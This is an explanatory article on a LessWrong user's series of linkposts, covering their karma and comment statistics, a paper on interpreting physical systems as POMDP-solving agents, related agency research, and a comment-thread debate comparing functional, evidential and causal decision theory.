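# The gears to ascension's linkposts of machine learning and alignment research on LessWrong

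## What was posted, and how the links were chosen and introduced

"The gears to ascension" is a user of LessWrong, a forum where researchers and others discuss AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm. The user has posted links to research and other material that they thought people in the field had missed, and gathered fifteen of these posts in a series called "Stuff I found online". Two of them are covered most fully below. A November 2022 post links a paper on what makes a physical system an agent, meaning something with beliefs and goals that acts on them. A November 2023 post links a paper on decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose.

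### The two forums

LessWrong is a public discussion site that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who want to reason and decide better. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, which partly explains why a site about human rationality has so many posts on AI, mathematics and decision theory. Some of those posts are linkposts, which mainly point to something published elsewhere, often with a framing note of a few sentences on why it is worth reading.

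Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. According to the site's FAQ, readers should upvote what they want to see more of, which may differ from what they think is correct. Users with more karma cast heavier votes, so a score of 30 doesn't necessarily mean that thirty readers upvoted. The home page ranks recent posts by a mix of age and karma, so a link that gets few votes early on soon drops out of view.

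The same team runs the AI Alignment Forum, a much narrower site for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. According to the forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, only about 50 to 100 members could post there without review as of about 2021. Everyone else can post on LessWrong, and a member or administrator may promote the post to the Alignment Forum. LessWrong puts an omega symbol beside posts that also belong to the Alignment Forum and keeps a separate Alignment Forum score for them.

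### The poster and the series

The gears to ascension's public profile is warm and a little odd. They want every human to be able to go to space often "and come back to a clean and cozy world". They invite blunt criticism and say they try to accept it but sometimes fail. They also say they are under no confidentiality agreement about AI and that researchers need to communicate more with one another.

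The gears to ascension created the series *Stuff I found online* on 31 January 2023, after its first post had appeared. They described it in one line as things that "didn't seem well enough known in the inter-agency safety/ai safety community" (the gears to ascension, 2023). "Inter-agency" here probably refers to safety among agents of any sort, human or artificial, rather than to government agencies, since they also use the phrase "inter-being misalignment" in their profile.

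So the gears to ascension chose links that were little known to a particular group of readers, regardless of subject or quality. The links are varied, and some post titles give little idea of their content. *The architecture of information* (2022) described Metaphor.systems that November, when it was a brand new web search engine built on AI language models. *A bunch of videos for intuition building* is an annotated list of YouTube clips on topics including neuroscience, fluids, neural networks and evolutionary game theory, with the advice to watch at double speed. In November 2023 the gears to ascension, in *"Benevolent [ie, Ruler] AI is a bad idea" and a suggested alternative*, linked an essay from the magazine Palladium. The gears to ascension (2023), in *Hinton*, linked a 15-minute research talk and the accompanying paper, though the title might suggest news about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer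 of neural networks.

The table lists the series as of autumn 2025, in the series' order. It leaves out the Shortform, a standing thread for brief notes, which had 6 karma and 315 comments. LessWrong's list shows rounded ages ("3y") instead of dates, so year ranges in the table are estimates.

| Post (titles shortened) | Date | Kind of item | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs | 5 Nov 2022 | Research paper | 13 | 2 |
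| Euclidean Symmetry Equivariant Machine Learning | 2022–23 | Research overview | 8 | 0 |
| Interactive learning from unlabeled instructions | 2022–23 | Doctoral research | 2 | 0 |
| Metaphor.systems | 2022–23 | Search engine | 25 | 9 |
| Stop Talking to Each Other and Start Buying Things | 2022–23 | Essay on social media | 1 | 14 |
| Call for submissions, ALIFE 2023 | 2022–23 | Conference notice | 29 | 4 |
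| Hinton: "mortal" efficient analog hardware | 1 Feb 2023 | Research talk and paper | 12 | 3 |
| Hunch seeds: Info bio | 2022–23 | Notes, judging by the title | 12 | 0 |
| How to Read Papers Efficiently | 2022–23 | Reading guide | 37 | 4 |
| A bunch of videos for intuition building | 2022–23 | Video list | 72 | 5 |
| FDT in an evolutionary environment | 27 Nov 2023 | Research paper | 30 | 47 |
| A bunch of videos in comments | 2023–24 | Video list | 10 | 62 |
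| gamers beware: modded Minecraft has new malware | 2023–24 | Security warning | 14 | 5 |
| "Benevolent AI is a bad idea" | 19 Nov 2023 | Magazine essay | 22 | 11 |
| AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto | 2025 | Research paper | 13 | 0 |

The fifteen posts have a median of 13 karma. The first list of videos has the most, with 72, nearly twice as much as the second-highest post, a guide to reading papers faster. The six posts that link a research paper, talk or project have a median of 12.5, compared with 22 for the other nine.

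Comments are even more unevenly distributed. Four posts have none, and three of those are research links. In the order of the table, the six research posts drew 2, 0, 0, 3, 47 and 0 comments, so one post accounts for nine-tenths of the comments on research posts, and most of its thread is an argument about decision theory in general. The second list of videos has 62 comments, but the videos themselves are posted there, as the title says. Karma does not predict discussion very well either. For example, the essay on social media has a score of 1 and fourteen comments.

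The omega symbol appears beside only one title, the call for submissions to ALIFE 2023, a conference on artificial life (the study of lifelike behaviour in simulations, robots and chemistry). All fifteen posts in the gears to ascension's *Stuff I found online* can also be opened on the Alignment Forum's own site, where they appear with Alignment Forum scores. These scores range from −3 for the social media essay to 23 for the first list of videos, with a median of 4, and presumably reflect how the Forum's members voted on LessWrong. They do not show that anyone promoted the posts, and there is no sign that anyone promoted the fourteen without the omega.

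### Which research areas the series covers

Agency is well represented in the table, but there is little on how several agents interact or on interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a trained neural network. A reader who knew only the best-known posts might expect the collection to cover all three.

Agency is the strongest candidate for a common theme. The November 2022 paper is directly about it, the ALIFE call had "Artificial Agency" in the name of its special session, and the Palladium essay deals with human agency and how AI might affect it. Decision theory is related because it studies how an agent should choose, though it usually assumes that there is an agent. On a generous count, four of the fifteen posts concern agency, and two of those are research papers.

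No post is devoted to multi-agent questions. The paper on decision theory comes closest, with a simulated evolution in which agents with different decision rules compete. The first list of videos also includes some clips on collective intelligence and game theory, and the ALIFE call lists multi-agent cooperation among many suggested topics.

The links' connection to interpretability is weaker still. The ALIFE call has a line on it too, and the post on equivariance has some bearing on it. A model is equivariant when transforming its input, say by rotating it, transforms its output in a matching way. The link is about building this symmetry into models rather than examining existing ones, but the poster tied it to "natural abstractions", the conjecture that very different minds will settle on many of the same concepts. If the conjecture holds, a network's inner workings should be easier for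 people to read. In the title of the November 2022 paper, "interpreting" refers to treating a physical system as if it had beliefs, not to interpretability.

The other research links cover machines learning from instructions without being given their meaning, analog computer hardware, and consciousness. These counts describe only the series, and the 315 comments in the Shortform may well contain a different mix.

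### The two framing notes

On 5 November 2022 the gears to ascension, in *[paper link] Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), introduced the agency paper in two sentences and then pasted in its abstract. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of choosing actions for reward when the true state can be observed only through imperfect signals.) The poster had found the paper while browsing Semantic Scholar, a free academic search engine. It was the only paper listed there as citing "Discovering Agents", a 2022 DeepMind paper that proposed a way to detect agents by their causal structure. The poster thought the new paper looked like "a promising refinement", and said that they would need some time to read it properly and would love to hear what others thought of it.

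"Refinement" is a guess here, and the abstract gives it little support. The abstract does not mention "Discovering Agents", and describes the work as building on an earlier idea, the interpretation map, which assigns to each physical state of a system a set of beliefs about the world outside. A list of citing papers does not show whether a paper refines the one it cites or mentions it in passing, as a rival or as background.

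A year later, on 27 November 2023, the gears to ascension was more guarded in introducing a paper. In *Found Paper* (2023), they wrote that they were not sure what to think of it, that it was long, and that they "haven't finished checking it for sanity". They posted it anyway because nobody had brought it to LessWrong and because "mighty few papers" cite the FDT paper. That 2017 paper, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, sets out functional decision theory, the rule of choosing as if one were setting the output of one's decision procedure everywhere it is run or predicted. Many LessWrong readers know the theory well. The poster ended the note by saying that the alternative was to leave the new paper "sitting open in a tab forever", and in the first comment asked again for thoughts on this paper in particular.

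In both notes, the poster was open about vouching only that the paper existed, was connected to a work the forum cared about, and had apparently escaped notice. Someone who recommends a paper has normally read it and vouches for it, so neither note is a recommendation in the usual sense. The karma on the two posts, 13 and 30, therefore cannot count as an endorsement of the papers by anyone who had checked them, including the poster.

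The poster also more or less made it a policy to link to papers before reading them in full. The series includes a reading guide that the poster and two other users adapted from a short text by S. Keshav. The guide's advice to researchers is to go through dozens to hundreds of abstracts a month and read only a few papers closely. It describes browsing the citation graph, the web of papers that cite one another, as "an incredibly powerful tool".

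### What a search through citations finds

For both posts, the gears to ascension took a paper the community already knew, opened the list of later papers that cite it, and looked for any that nobody had discussed. This method works best when the list is short, as it was in both cases. "Discovering Agents" was less than three months old in November 2022, so hardly anyone had had time to cite it. The FDT paper was six years old, so its short list means that few academics had taken up the theory.

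The method worked best in the second case. The paper on FDT and evolution had been online since May 2020, but it took three and a half years to reach LessWrong, where FDT is well known. By then, someone who read only new papers would have had no reason to come across it, while someone working forward from the FDT paper would very likely have found it.

The method still has large gaps. It returns only papers whose authors knew the starting work and chose to cite it, so it misses biologists or control engineers who worked on the same question using different terms, as well as anything older than the starting paper. It also misses most replies on LessWrong, because academic search engines cover forum posts poorly, and much of the discussion of both of these topics happened on forums. If the starting paper is famous, the method returns hundreds or thousands of papers, so many that appearing on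 the list no longer distinguishes a paper.

This fits a little awkwardly with the purpose of the series, because a search that starts from the community's favourite papers will mostly find authors already close to the community. At least two of the other research links came by different routes. A friend sent the doctoral work on unlabeled instructions, and the link on consciousness came from Bluesky, a social network, according to the post's title. Both are further from the forum's usual reading than the two papers found through citations, and neither post has any comments.

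### The poster's view on sharing ideas

The gears to ascension runs a series on overlooked research, but in a passage of their profile dated 29 December 2024, they say they would generally prefer people to "publicly share fewer ideas about how to do anything useful with current AI". They count "weak alignment" as useful in this sense, along with added capability. Their reasoning seems to be that a technique that makes today's models a bit more obedient also makes them better products, and so strengthens the organisations competing to build them.

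The poster makes an exception for publishing ideas that reliably clarify the underlying problem, misalignment between beings of any kind, enough to outweigh the harm of making those organisations more competitive. The poster says they are subject to this rule too.

How far the series fits the rule is debatable. Fourteen of the fifteen posts predate that passage, so they may reflect an earlier view. Linking to a public paper also reveals less than sharing a new idea would, but the series was meant to draw attention to such papers, and attention is how obscure results come to be used. A formal definition of agency, or a comparison of decision rules in a toy simulation, is far from anything a company could sell and might even qualify for the exception. But the exception depends on what an idea "reliably" delivers, which is hard to judge before finishing the paper.

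The Hinton link is the hardest to reconcile with the rule. It is about hardware that would run neural networks on far less power, which is very useful research for AI developers. In the note, the gears to ascension did not discuss that use and said they were interested in how such hardware might change the "shape of selfhood" of an AI running on it.

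## A paper on when a system counts as an agent

People often explain behaviour by beliefs and goals. For example, they might say a driver turns left because she wants to reach the station and thinks it is that way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. In "Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs" (2022), Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo worked out when such an explanation is mathematically consistent for a physical system. They define an agent as a system together with an interpretation under which it solves a POMDP, a decision problem with a partly hidden state.

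### The decision problem

A POMDP consists of sets of hidden states, actions and sensor values, together with a transition rule and a reward function. The transition rule, $\kappa(h', s \mid h, a)$, gives the probability that the world moves to hidden state $h'$ and produces sensor value $s$ when the chooser takes action $a$ in hidden state $h$. The reward $r(h, a)$ depends on the hidden state and the action.

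Since the chooser cannot see $h$, the best available substitute is a belief $b$, which gives a probability to each hidden state. After action $a$ and sensor value $s$, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, turns $b$ into a new belief $b'$:

$$b'(h') = \frac{\sum_{h} \kappa(h', s \mid h, a)\, b(h)}{\sum_{h, h''} \kappa(h'', s \mid h, a)\, b(h)}$$

The top line is the probability of ending up in $h'$ and seeing $s$, and the bottom line is the probability of seeing $s$ at all. An optimal policy $\pi^*$ then picks the action with the highest expected reward, counting both the present step and the future:

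$$\pi^*(b) = \arg\max_{a} \Big( \sum_{h} b(h)\, r(h,a) + \gamma \sum_{s, h, h'} \kappa(h', s \mid h, a)\, b(h)\, V^*(b') \Big)$$

Here $V^*$ is the largest total reward one can expect starting from a given belief. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because $V^*$ depends on the updated belief, an action can be worth taking just for the information it provides.

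### From physical states to beliefs

Biehl and Virgo describe a physical system as a machine with internal states $m$. An input $i$ moves the machine from $m$ to a new state $m'$, possibly at random, and each state has a fixed output $\omega(m)$, which serves as the action. An observer supplies probabilities through an interpretation map $\psi$, where $\psi(h \mid m)$ is the probability of hidden state $h$ that the observer reads into machine state $m$, so nothing inside the machine has to look like a probability. The map comes from Virgo, Biehl and McGregor's *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), which dealt with systems that take in information but do not act on it.

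The observer cannot choose the map freely. When the machine changes state, the belief attached to the new state must be the one that Bayes' theorem requires, given the old belief, the action and the input:

$$\psi(h' \mid m') = \frac{\sum_{h} \kappa(h', i \mid h, \omega(m))\, \psi(h \mid m)}{\sum_{h, h''} \kappa(h'', i \mid h, \omega(m))\, \psi(h \mid m)}$$

This must hold for every $m'$ that can follow $m$ on input $i$, unless the attributed belief gives $i$ probability zero. Bayes' theorem doesn't define an updated belief in that case, so any new belief is allowed.

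The machine must also act optimally on the beliefs that the map gives it:

$$\omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m))$$

Neither condition involves the machine's real surroundings, so a system can qualify as an agent with beliefs that are consistent but completely wrong. The machine never receives the reward, because the reward is part of the observer's description.

To prove that such machines exist, Biehl and Virgo built one from Edward Sondik's 1978 solution to a POMDP with two hidden states. The machine's state is a single number between 0 and 1, which under the map represents the probability of one hidden state. The output switches from one action to the other when this number crosses 0.1188.

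### An illustration: a thermostat with one bit of memory

A simpler example is a thermostat that remembers only its last reading, "cold" or "warm". Each reading is right 80% of the time. The natural map assigns the memory "warm" a belief of 0.8 that the room is warm, and the memory "cold" a belief of 0.8 that it is cold. Whether this map is consistent depends on the transition rule the observer pairs with it.

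Suppose first that a fair coin flip decides the room's state afresh at each step and the sensor then reads the new state. Old readings carry no information about the new state, so after a "warm" reading the probability of a warm room is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

whatever the memory held before. The map is consistent. Now let the reward be 1 for heating a cold room or leaving a warm one alone, and 0 otherwise. After a "cold" reading, heating has an expected reward of 0.8 and doing nothing has 0.2. The action has no effect on the next coin flip, so only the immediate reward matters, and a thermostat that heats after "cold" and rests after "warm" is optimal. It meets both conditions.

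Suppose instead that the room's state never changes. After one "warm" reading, the belief is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. A second "warm" reading multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, which is a probability of 16/17. But the memory is in the same state after two "warm" readings as after one, and a single state cannot represent both 0.8 and 16/17. Only a probability of 0 or 1 stays the same when the reading repeats, and no later reading can change it. The only possible belief is therefore a constant certainty, such as "the room is warm", whatever the sensor shows.

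In that case the thermostat fails the second condition as well. Both memory states now carry the same belief, and $\pi^*$ gives one action for each belief, so a thermostat that heats after "cold" and rests after "warm" cannot be following it. A better memory would solve the problem. Virgo and colleagues describe a machine that stores only the difference between the counts of two observations, which is enough to infer which of two biases a coin has. A thermostat with such a counter could represent odds of $4^d$ to 1 in favour of "warm", where $d$ is the number of "warm" readings minus the number of "cold" ones.

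The coin-flip room also shows that a machine's wiring does little to determine how to interpret it, since different interpretations can fit the same wiring perfectly. An observer could instead assume that the sensor is wrong 80% of the time and that the goal is to heat warm rooms. When the sensor reads "cold", the thermostat then "believes" that the room is probably warm and heats it, which is optimal for that goal.

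### What the definition rules out

Every machine without randomness has at least one interpretation, even a rock, which has only one state and one possible action. To construct one, let the hidden state be a copy of the machine's memory that changes with each input just as the memory does, with every sensor value equally likely. The reward is 1 for whatever the machine actually does in that state and 0 for anything else. Each machine state $m$ then represents certainty that the hidden state is $m$. These beliefs update correctly, and the machine earns the maximum reward at every step.

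Randomness greatly restricts which interpretations are possible. Virgo and colleagues showed that if every state of a finite machine can follow every other under every input, the attributed belief must be the same in all states. This holds however unlikely the transitions are. Suppose the thermostat's memory bit ends up in the wrong state once in a million steps. Both memory states must then be assigned the same belief, and so must have the same output. A thermostat that heats only after "cold" therefore has no POMDP interpretation, unless the observer counts the disturbance as a further input. The definition admits a rock but excludes a slightly faulty thermostat, which is hard to reconcile with what people mean by "agent". The problem is that the definition requires exact Bayesian updating. Virgo and colleagues suggested approximate versions as future work.

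### Comparison with "Discovering Agents"

The gears to ascension had guessed that Biehl and Virgo were refining *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). That paper defines an agent differently than they do, roughly as a system that would change how it behaves if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks water very well, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

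The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. The mouse ends up on the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time and choosing left 30%. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to find out, the mouse starts choosing left, and this change of policy is the evidence that it is an agent.

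Further experiments distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turned this reasoning into algorithms that use the results of such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are goals. They proved the output correct under five assumptions. One is that every agent plays optimally after every change, which is a strong assumption for a real mouse.

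The two definitions classify the thermostat differently. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains that the thermostat would then run the cooler more whenever the temperature drops, lowering it further. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built the device differently. Similarly, they generally don't consider a trained policy that no longer learns to be an agent, but they do count the training process as one.

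Swapping the heater for a cooler doesn't change whether the thermostat counts as an agent under Biehl and Virgo's definition. The thermostat's states, inputs and outputs stay the same, so every interpretation that fitted it before still fits. Under such an interpretation, it may have a false belief about what its output does.

The two papers address different questions, so "refinement" was the wrong word. Kenton and colleagues ask whether a system's behaviour depends on the effects of its actions, which requires experiments on the world around it. Biehl and Virgo ask whether an observer can describe a system's internal changes as reasoning, which requires examining only the inside of the system.

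The approaches could still be useful together. If the hidden state includes how the actions work, a machine that learns about that state will also adapt when the actions start to work differently. Levine describes a related theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who both co-wrote "Discovering Agents". If an agent learns of each change in its environment and responds almost optimally across a wide range of changes, an observer who already knows its goal can recover from its choices an approximately correct causal model of whatever is relevant to that goal. If the observer doesn't know the goal, the same behaviour fits many combinations of model and goal. The theorem leaves open whether or how the agent represents the model internally, and an interpretation map is one way to approach that question.

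### Shmi's question about worms and navigation apps

The linkpost drew two comments. Shmi, another LessWrong user, asked whether the approach makes any testable predictions, and whether worms or a phone's navigation app are agents. The gears to ascension replied with a note to themselves, "todo: figure out and reply".

Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with an interpretation, so their definition can't settle whether a worm by itself is an agent. Virgo and colleagues point out that whether a particular interpretation fits is in principle an empirical matter, since researchers can measure how a system's state changes with its inputs. For a worm, they might propose a POMDP about finding food by smell and a map from nerve activity to beliefs about where the food is. The proposal fails if a new smell leads to a state whose assigned belief is not the one Bayes' theorem requires,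 or if two states with the same belief produce different movements. If it passes, other interpretations may pass too.

The navigation app is an easier case. Such apps typically estimate the phone's position from noisy signals and look for the fastest route, which is close to solving a POMDP whose reward falls with travel time. The solution probably isn't exact, because real software approximates. Virgo and colleagues allow that facts outside the machine, such as a designer's intention or a history of natural selection, might favour one interpretation over others, and one can ask the app's designers what they intended.

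Under "Discovering Agents", the test would instead be whether the worm learns to move away from a smell after someone changes what happens when it moves towards it. An app that reroutes when it is told a road is closed shows some adaptation of this kind. If only the company can correct the app's map, then by the reasoning about thermostats the agent is the app together with the company.

### Later work

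Biehl and Virgo revised their paper in July 2025, and by then Virgo had developed the idea further with other colleagues. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) considered only outward behaviour, not internal states. The goal in their framework is to make some success event happen at least once. They proved that for any deterministic behaviour there is an imagined environment and goal for which that behaviour is the only optimal one. They did this by choosing an environment in which any departure from the behaviour permanently rules out success.

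They call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone hoping to recognise agents by their behaviour, since being optimal for some goal doesn't set a system apart. The more technical companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contrasts this with earlier work that offered algorithms for telling agents from non-agents. Those algorithms assume that the two classes are well defined, and McGregor and his co-authors doubt that the line exists even in principle. This is a more general but less encouraging answer to Shmi than the 2022 paper could give.

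Under the same framework, the beliefs attributed to an agent can differ from the actual probabilities. Suppose that with probability 0.9 an agent succeeds on its first step and enters environment X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it enters environment Y, where only action B brings success. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in. It should choose B, although X is far more likely, because in X it has already succeeded and a second success adds nothing. To an observer who infers beliefs from behaviour, the agent acts as if it were sure of being in Y. McGregor and colleagues call the resulting rule "value-laden filtering". It updates the attributed beliefs by Bayes' theorem, with the added assumption that the agent has not yet succeeded.

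In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but researchers in artificial life have since built many devices that do their jobs with no apparent model. Virgo and Biehl worked together again, with colleagues, to revisit the claim in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025). They represented a belief as the set of states the environment might be in, instead of using probabilities. A regulator is good if, from some starting point, it keeps itself and its environment within acceptable limits forever, as when a thermostat holds a room between 19 and 25 °C. They proved that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment that update consistently, and as believing at every step that its goal is met.

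The proof also covers a doorstop, which has only one state, so the belief that the theorem assigns to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that this interpretation is trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. Most interesting systems lie between the two, but Virgo and colleagues don't yet have a way to measure where a system falls. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) applies interpretation maps to a related result in control theory and cites the POMDP paper as an earlier application.

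There is still no way to choose between interpretations. McGregor and colleagues list this among the limits of their framework and suspect that the answer has to do with limited memory and computing power. In September 2026 Levine still described defining goals and beliefs as work for mathematicians to do. Meanwhile, researchers measure AI agency by results, which doesn't require deciding what a system believes or wants. They estimate the length of task that a system completes about half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. By May 2026 that length had reached about sixteen hours on one set of software tasks.

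## A paper on decision theory and the dispute in its comments

An agent that maximises expected reward has to work out what reward to expect from each action. Decision theorists disagree about how to do this when the choice is evidence about the world, for instance because somebody has already predicted it. The paper that the gears to ascension linked in November 2023 compares two of the main answers, but most of the 47 comments on the linkpost discuss a third answer.

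### Three ways to value a choice

The usual test case is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with a 99% success rate has put the million in the opaque box if and only if they expected the player to take that box alone.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The opaque box already contains the million or it doesn't. If it does with probability $q$, the opaque box alone is worth $1{,}000{,}000q$ and both boxes are worth $1{,}000{,}000q + 1{,}000$, so CDT recommends taking both whatever $q$ is.

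Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected value given that it is chosen. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The expected value of taking both is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so EDT recommends taking one box.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out in *Functional Decision Theory*, the player chooses as if the choice also determined the predictor's calculation of it. A different choice would have meant a different prediction, so a player who follows FDT takes one box too.

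EDT and FDT lead to different choices in other problems. In the smoking lesion problem, a gene causes both cancer and an urge to smoke, while smoking is harmless. In the usual telling, an EDT agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the gene. CDT and FDT agents have no reason to abstain. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay once they reach the city. CDT and EDT travellers would have nothing to gain by paying after they arrived, so the driver predicts that they won't pay and leaves them in the desert. FDT travellers would pay, so they get the ride.

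### Topper's evolutionary contest

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) wanted to show that FDT also succeeds outside such puzzles. Topper applied the theory to more classical game theory problems, argued that it also suits human problems, and made it more concrete by having agents with different theories compete in a simulated population. In such contests, a theory spreads when the agents using it score well.

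The result can depend on what the agents know about each other. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs invented here for illustration, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the victim gets 0. CDT agents always defect. If FDT agents can recognise each other, they cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else. When they make up a share $x$ of the population, they average $3x + (1 - x) = 1 + 2x$, while CDT agents average 1, so FDT spreads from any starting share.

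If nobody can tell who uses which theory, an FDT agent expects $3x$ from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates once FDT's share $x$ passes one third. But a CDT agent then averages $5x + (1 - x) = 1 + 4x$, which is more than $3x$. CDT spreads until FDT agents are down to a third of the population and start defecting too. FDT agents become less common even though they always choose the better of their two options, because a theory spreads only if its users earn more than their competitors. Which theory wins therefore depends partly on the games and the information that the modeller has chosen.

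jacob_cannell, a LessWrong user who wrote 21 of the 47 comments, objected that Topper had tested FDT only against "the obviously inferior CDT". This is correct for the simulation, which left EDT out, though the paper does discuss how FDT differs from both rivals. Topper describes CDT as the current standard and as largely seen as superior to EDT, which makes it a natural opponent. The omission matters all the same. An EDT agent also cooperates with a copy of itself, since its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate. A win over CDT in games between copies therefore can't show that FDT is better than EDT.

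### The case for EDT alone

jacob_cannell went much further than this objection. They considered the forum's interest in decision theory a local peculiarity, and said that researchers in machine learning simply assume EDT. On this view the value of an act is the utility of each possible future weighted by its probability given the act, and the hard part is predicting the future with limited computing power.

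Some commenters on the gears to ascension's post accused EDT of confusing correlation with causation. CronoDAS cited well-known medical data in which the better treatment for kidney stones has the worse overall record, because the size of the stones distorts the comparison. They argued that an agent using EDT would look at the combined figures and choose the worse treatment. quetzal_rainbow made a similar point with the correlation between storks and human births. jacob_cannell answered that a competent world model would account for stone size and would not predict more babies from more storks. That is a good answer, at least where the agent knows about the confounding factor, because EDT requires an agent to condition on everything it knows, not just the combined figures.

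The claim about machine learning held up less well. jacob_cannell's example was AIXI, an idealized learning agent that considers every computable model of its environment. rotatingpaguro had thought that AIXI used CDT, because its actions are inputs to those models and the models don't have to predict them. jacob_cannell replied that a model could still learn that the action predicts what is in the box. rotatingpaguro pointed out that having actions as inputs doesn't distinguish the two theories, and promised to continue the discussion but didn't.

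### The letter about termites

The highest-scoring comment, with 11 karma, was Heighn's reply that EDT fails in XOR blackmail. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) had described a related problem about a possible scandal. In Heighn's version, a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter. It sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true (the "XOR"): the house is sound and she will pay $1,000, or the house is infested and she will not pay.

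Once the letter arrives, EDT pays. Paying means that the house is sound and the loss is $1,000, while refusing means that it is infested. Heighn objected that the payment has no influence on the termites, and compared the two policies before any letter is sent:

| Policy | House infested | House sound |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
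| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

If the probability of infestation is $p$, the expected results in dollars are

$$\text{EDT: } -1{,}000{,}000\,p - 1{,}000\,(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{FDT: } -1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

If $p$ is 1%, for example, ten in every thousand homeowners have termites under either policy. Among a thousand EDT homeowners, the 990 without termites each receive a letter and pay $1,000. Among a thousand FDT homeowners, only the ten with termites receive a letter, and nobody pays. quetzal_rainbow, who gave these formulas in the thread, also mistakenly said that FDT agents never receive the letter, when in fact they receive it exactly when their house has termites.

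jacob_cannell replied that the problem says to assume that the letter has arrived. This leaves only two possible worlds, and the one in which she pays is better by $999,000. Before any letter came, an EDT agent would bind itself to refuse, just as FDT recommends. But afterwards, jacob_cannell said, FDT throws away $1 million by keeping to a commitment that nobody made.

The last step of the argument is the weakest, because if the owner of an infested house were the kind of person who pays, she would have the same termites and just wouldn't get the letter. jacob_cannell can still fairly say that someone who already has the letter doesn't know whether her house is infested, and that EDT tells her to go by the evidence.

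XOR blackmail is also weak support for FDT in particular, because CDT gets the same $-1{,}000{,}000p$. CDT refuses to pay too, since paying doesn't cause the house to be sound.

### A dollar in a transparent box

JBlack offered a case in which CDT would do no better than EDT. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1 or $100 and may take the money or leave it. Omega, a perfect predictor, filled the box beforehand. If Omega predicted that the agent would take $1 on seeing it, Omega put in $1 with 99% probability and $100 otherwise. If Omega predicted that the agent would leave the $1, the probabilities were reversed.

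An EDT agent takes whatever it sees, because the contents are already settled. It averages 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $100 = $1.99. An FDT agent chooses a strategy for both amounts it might see, which is to leave $1 and take $100. It averages 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $0 = $99.

jacob_cannell denied that this was a fair comparison. Decision theories have to face identical situations with identical options, and JBlack's story contains three:

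- The agent sees $1. Taking it is better, and FDT leaves it.
- The agent sees $100, and both theories take it.
- The agent has not looked yet and can bind itself in advance. EDT then commits to leaving the $1, and does as well as FDT.

Tapatakt added two more cases. In one, the agent is about to look but has no way to commit itself. In the other, it learns the rules only after seeing the box. FDT averages $99 in both, and EDT averages $1.99. Tapatakt compared FDT's occasional lost dollar to losing a bet that a die will land on 1 to 5, and argued that nobody should prefer a bet on 6 just because the die happened to land on 6.

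jacob_cannell doubted that a computer could run FDT without modifying itself, which would count as a commitment. This doubt seems misplaced. A program can work out the best strategy for both sights, look up the entry for the one in front of it, and act on it, without rewriting any of its own code. JBlack had said much the same: FDT simply tells an agent who sees $1 to leave it.

A better objection concerned when to measure utility. If the agent learns the rules only after seeing the box, beforehand it could be in any of countless situations, including some with opposite rules or with an "anti-Omega" that punishes FDT agents. jacob_cannell argued that judging the agent by its average utility in this one game uses knowledge it didn't have. They compared the case for FDT to Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff determines a decision.

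Tapatakt replied that an FDT agent resolves to leave the dollar under rules like these but can do something else under other rules. The agent also can't tell whether it is the real agent or the model in Omega's prediction, so it has to choose for both. Tapatakt added that someone could invent a punisher like anti-Omega for any theory.

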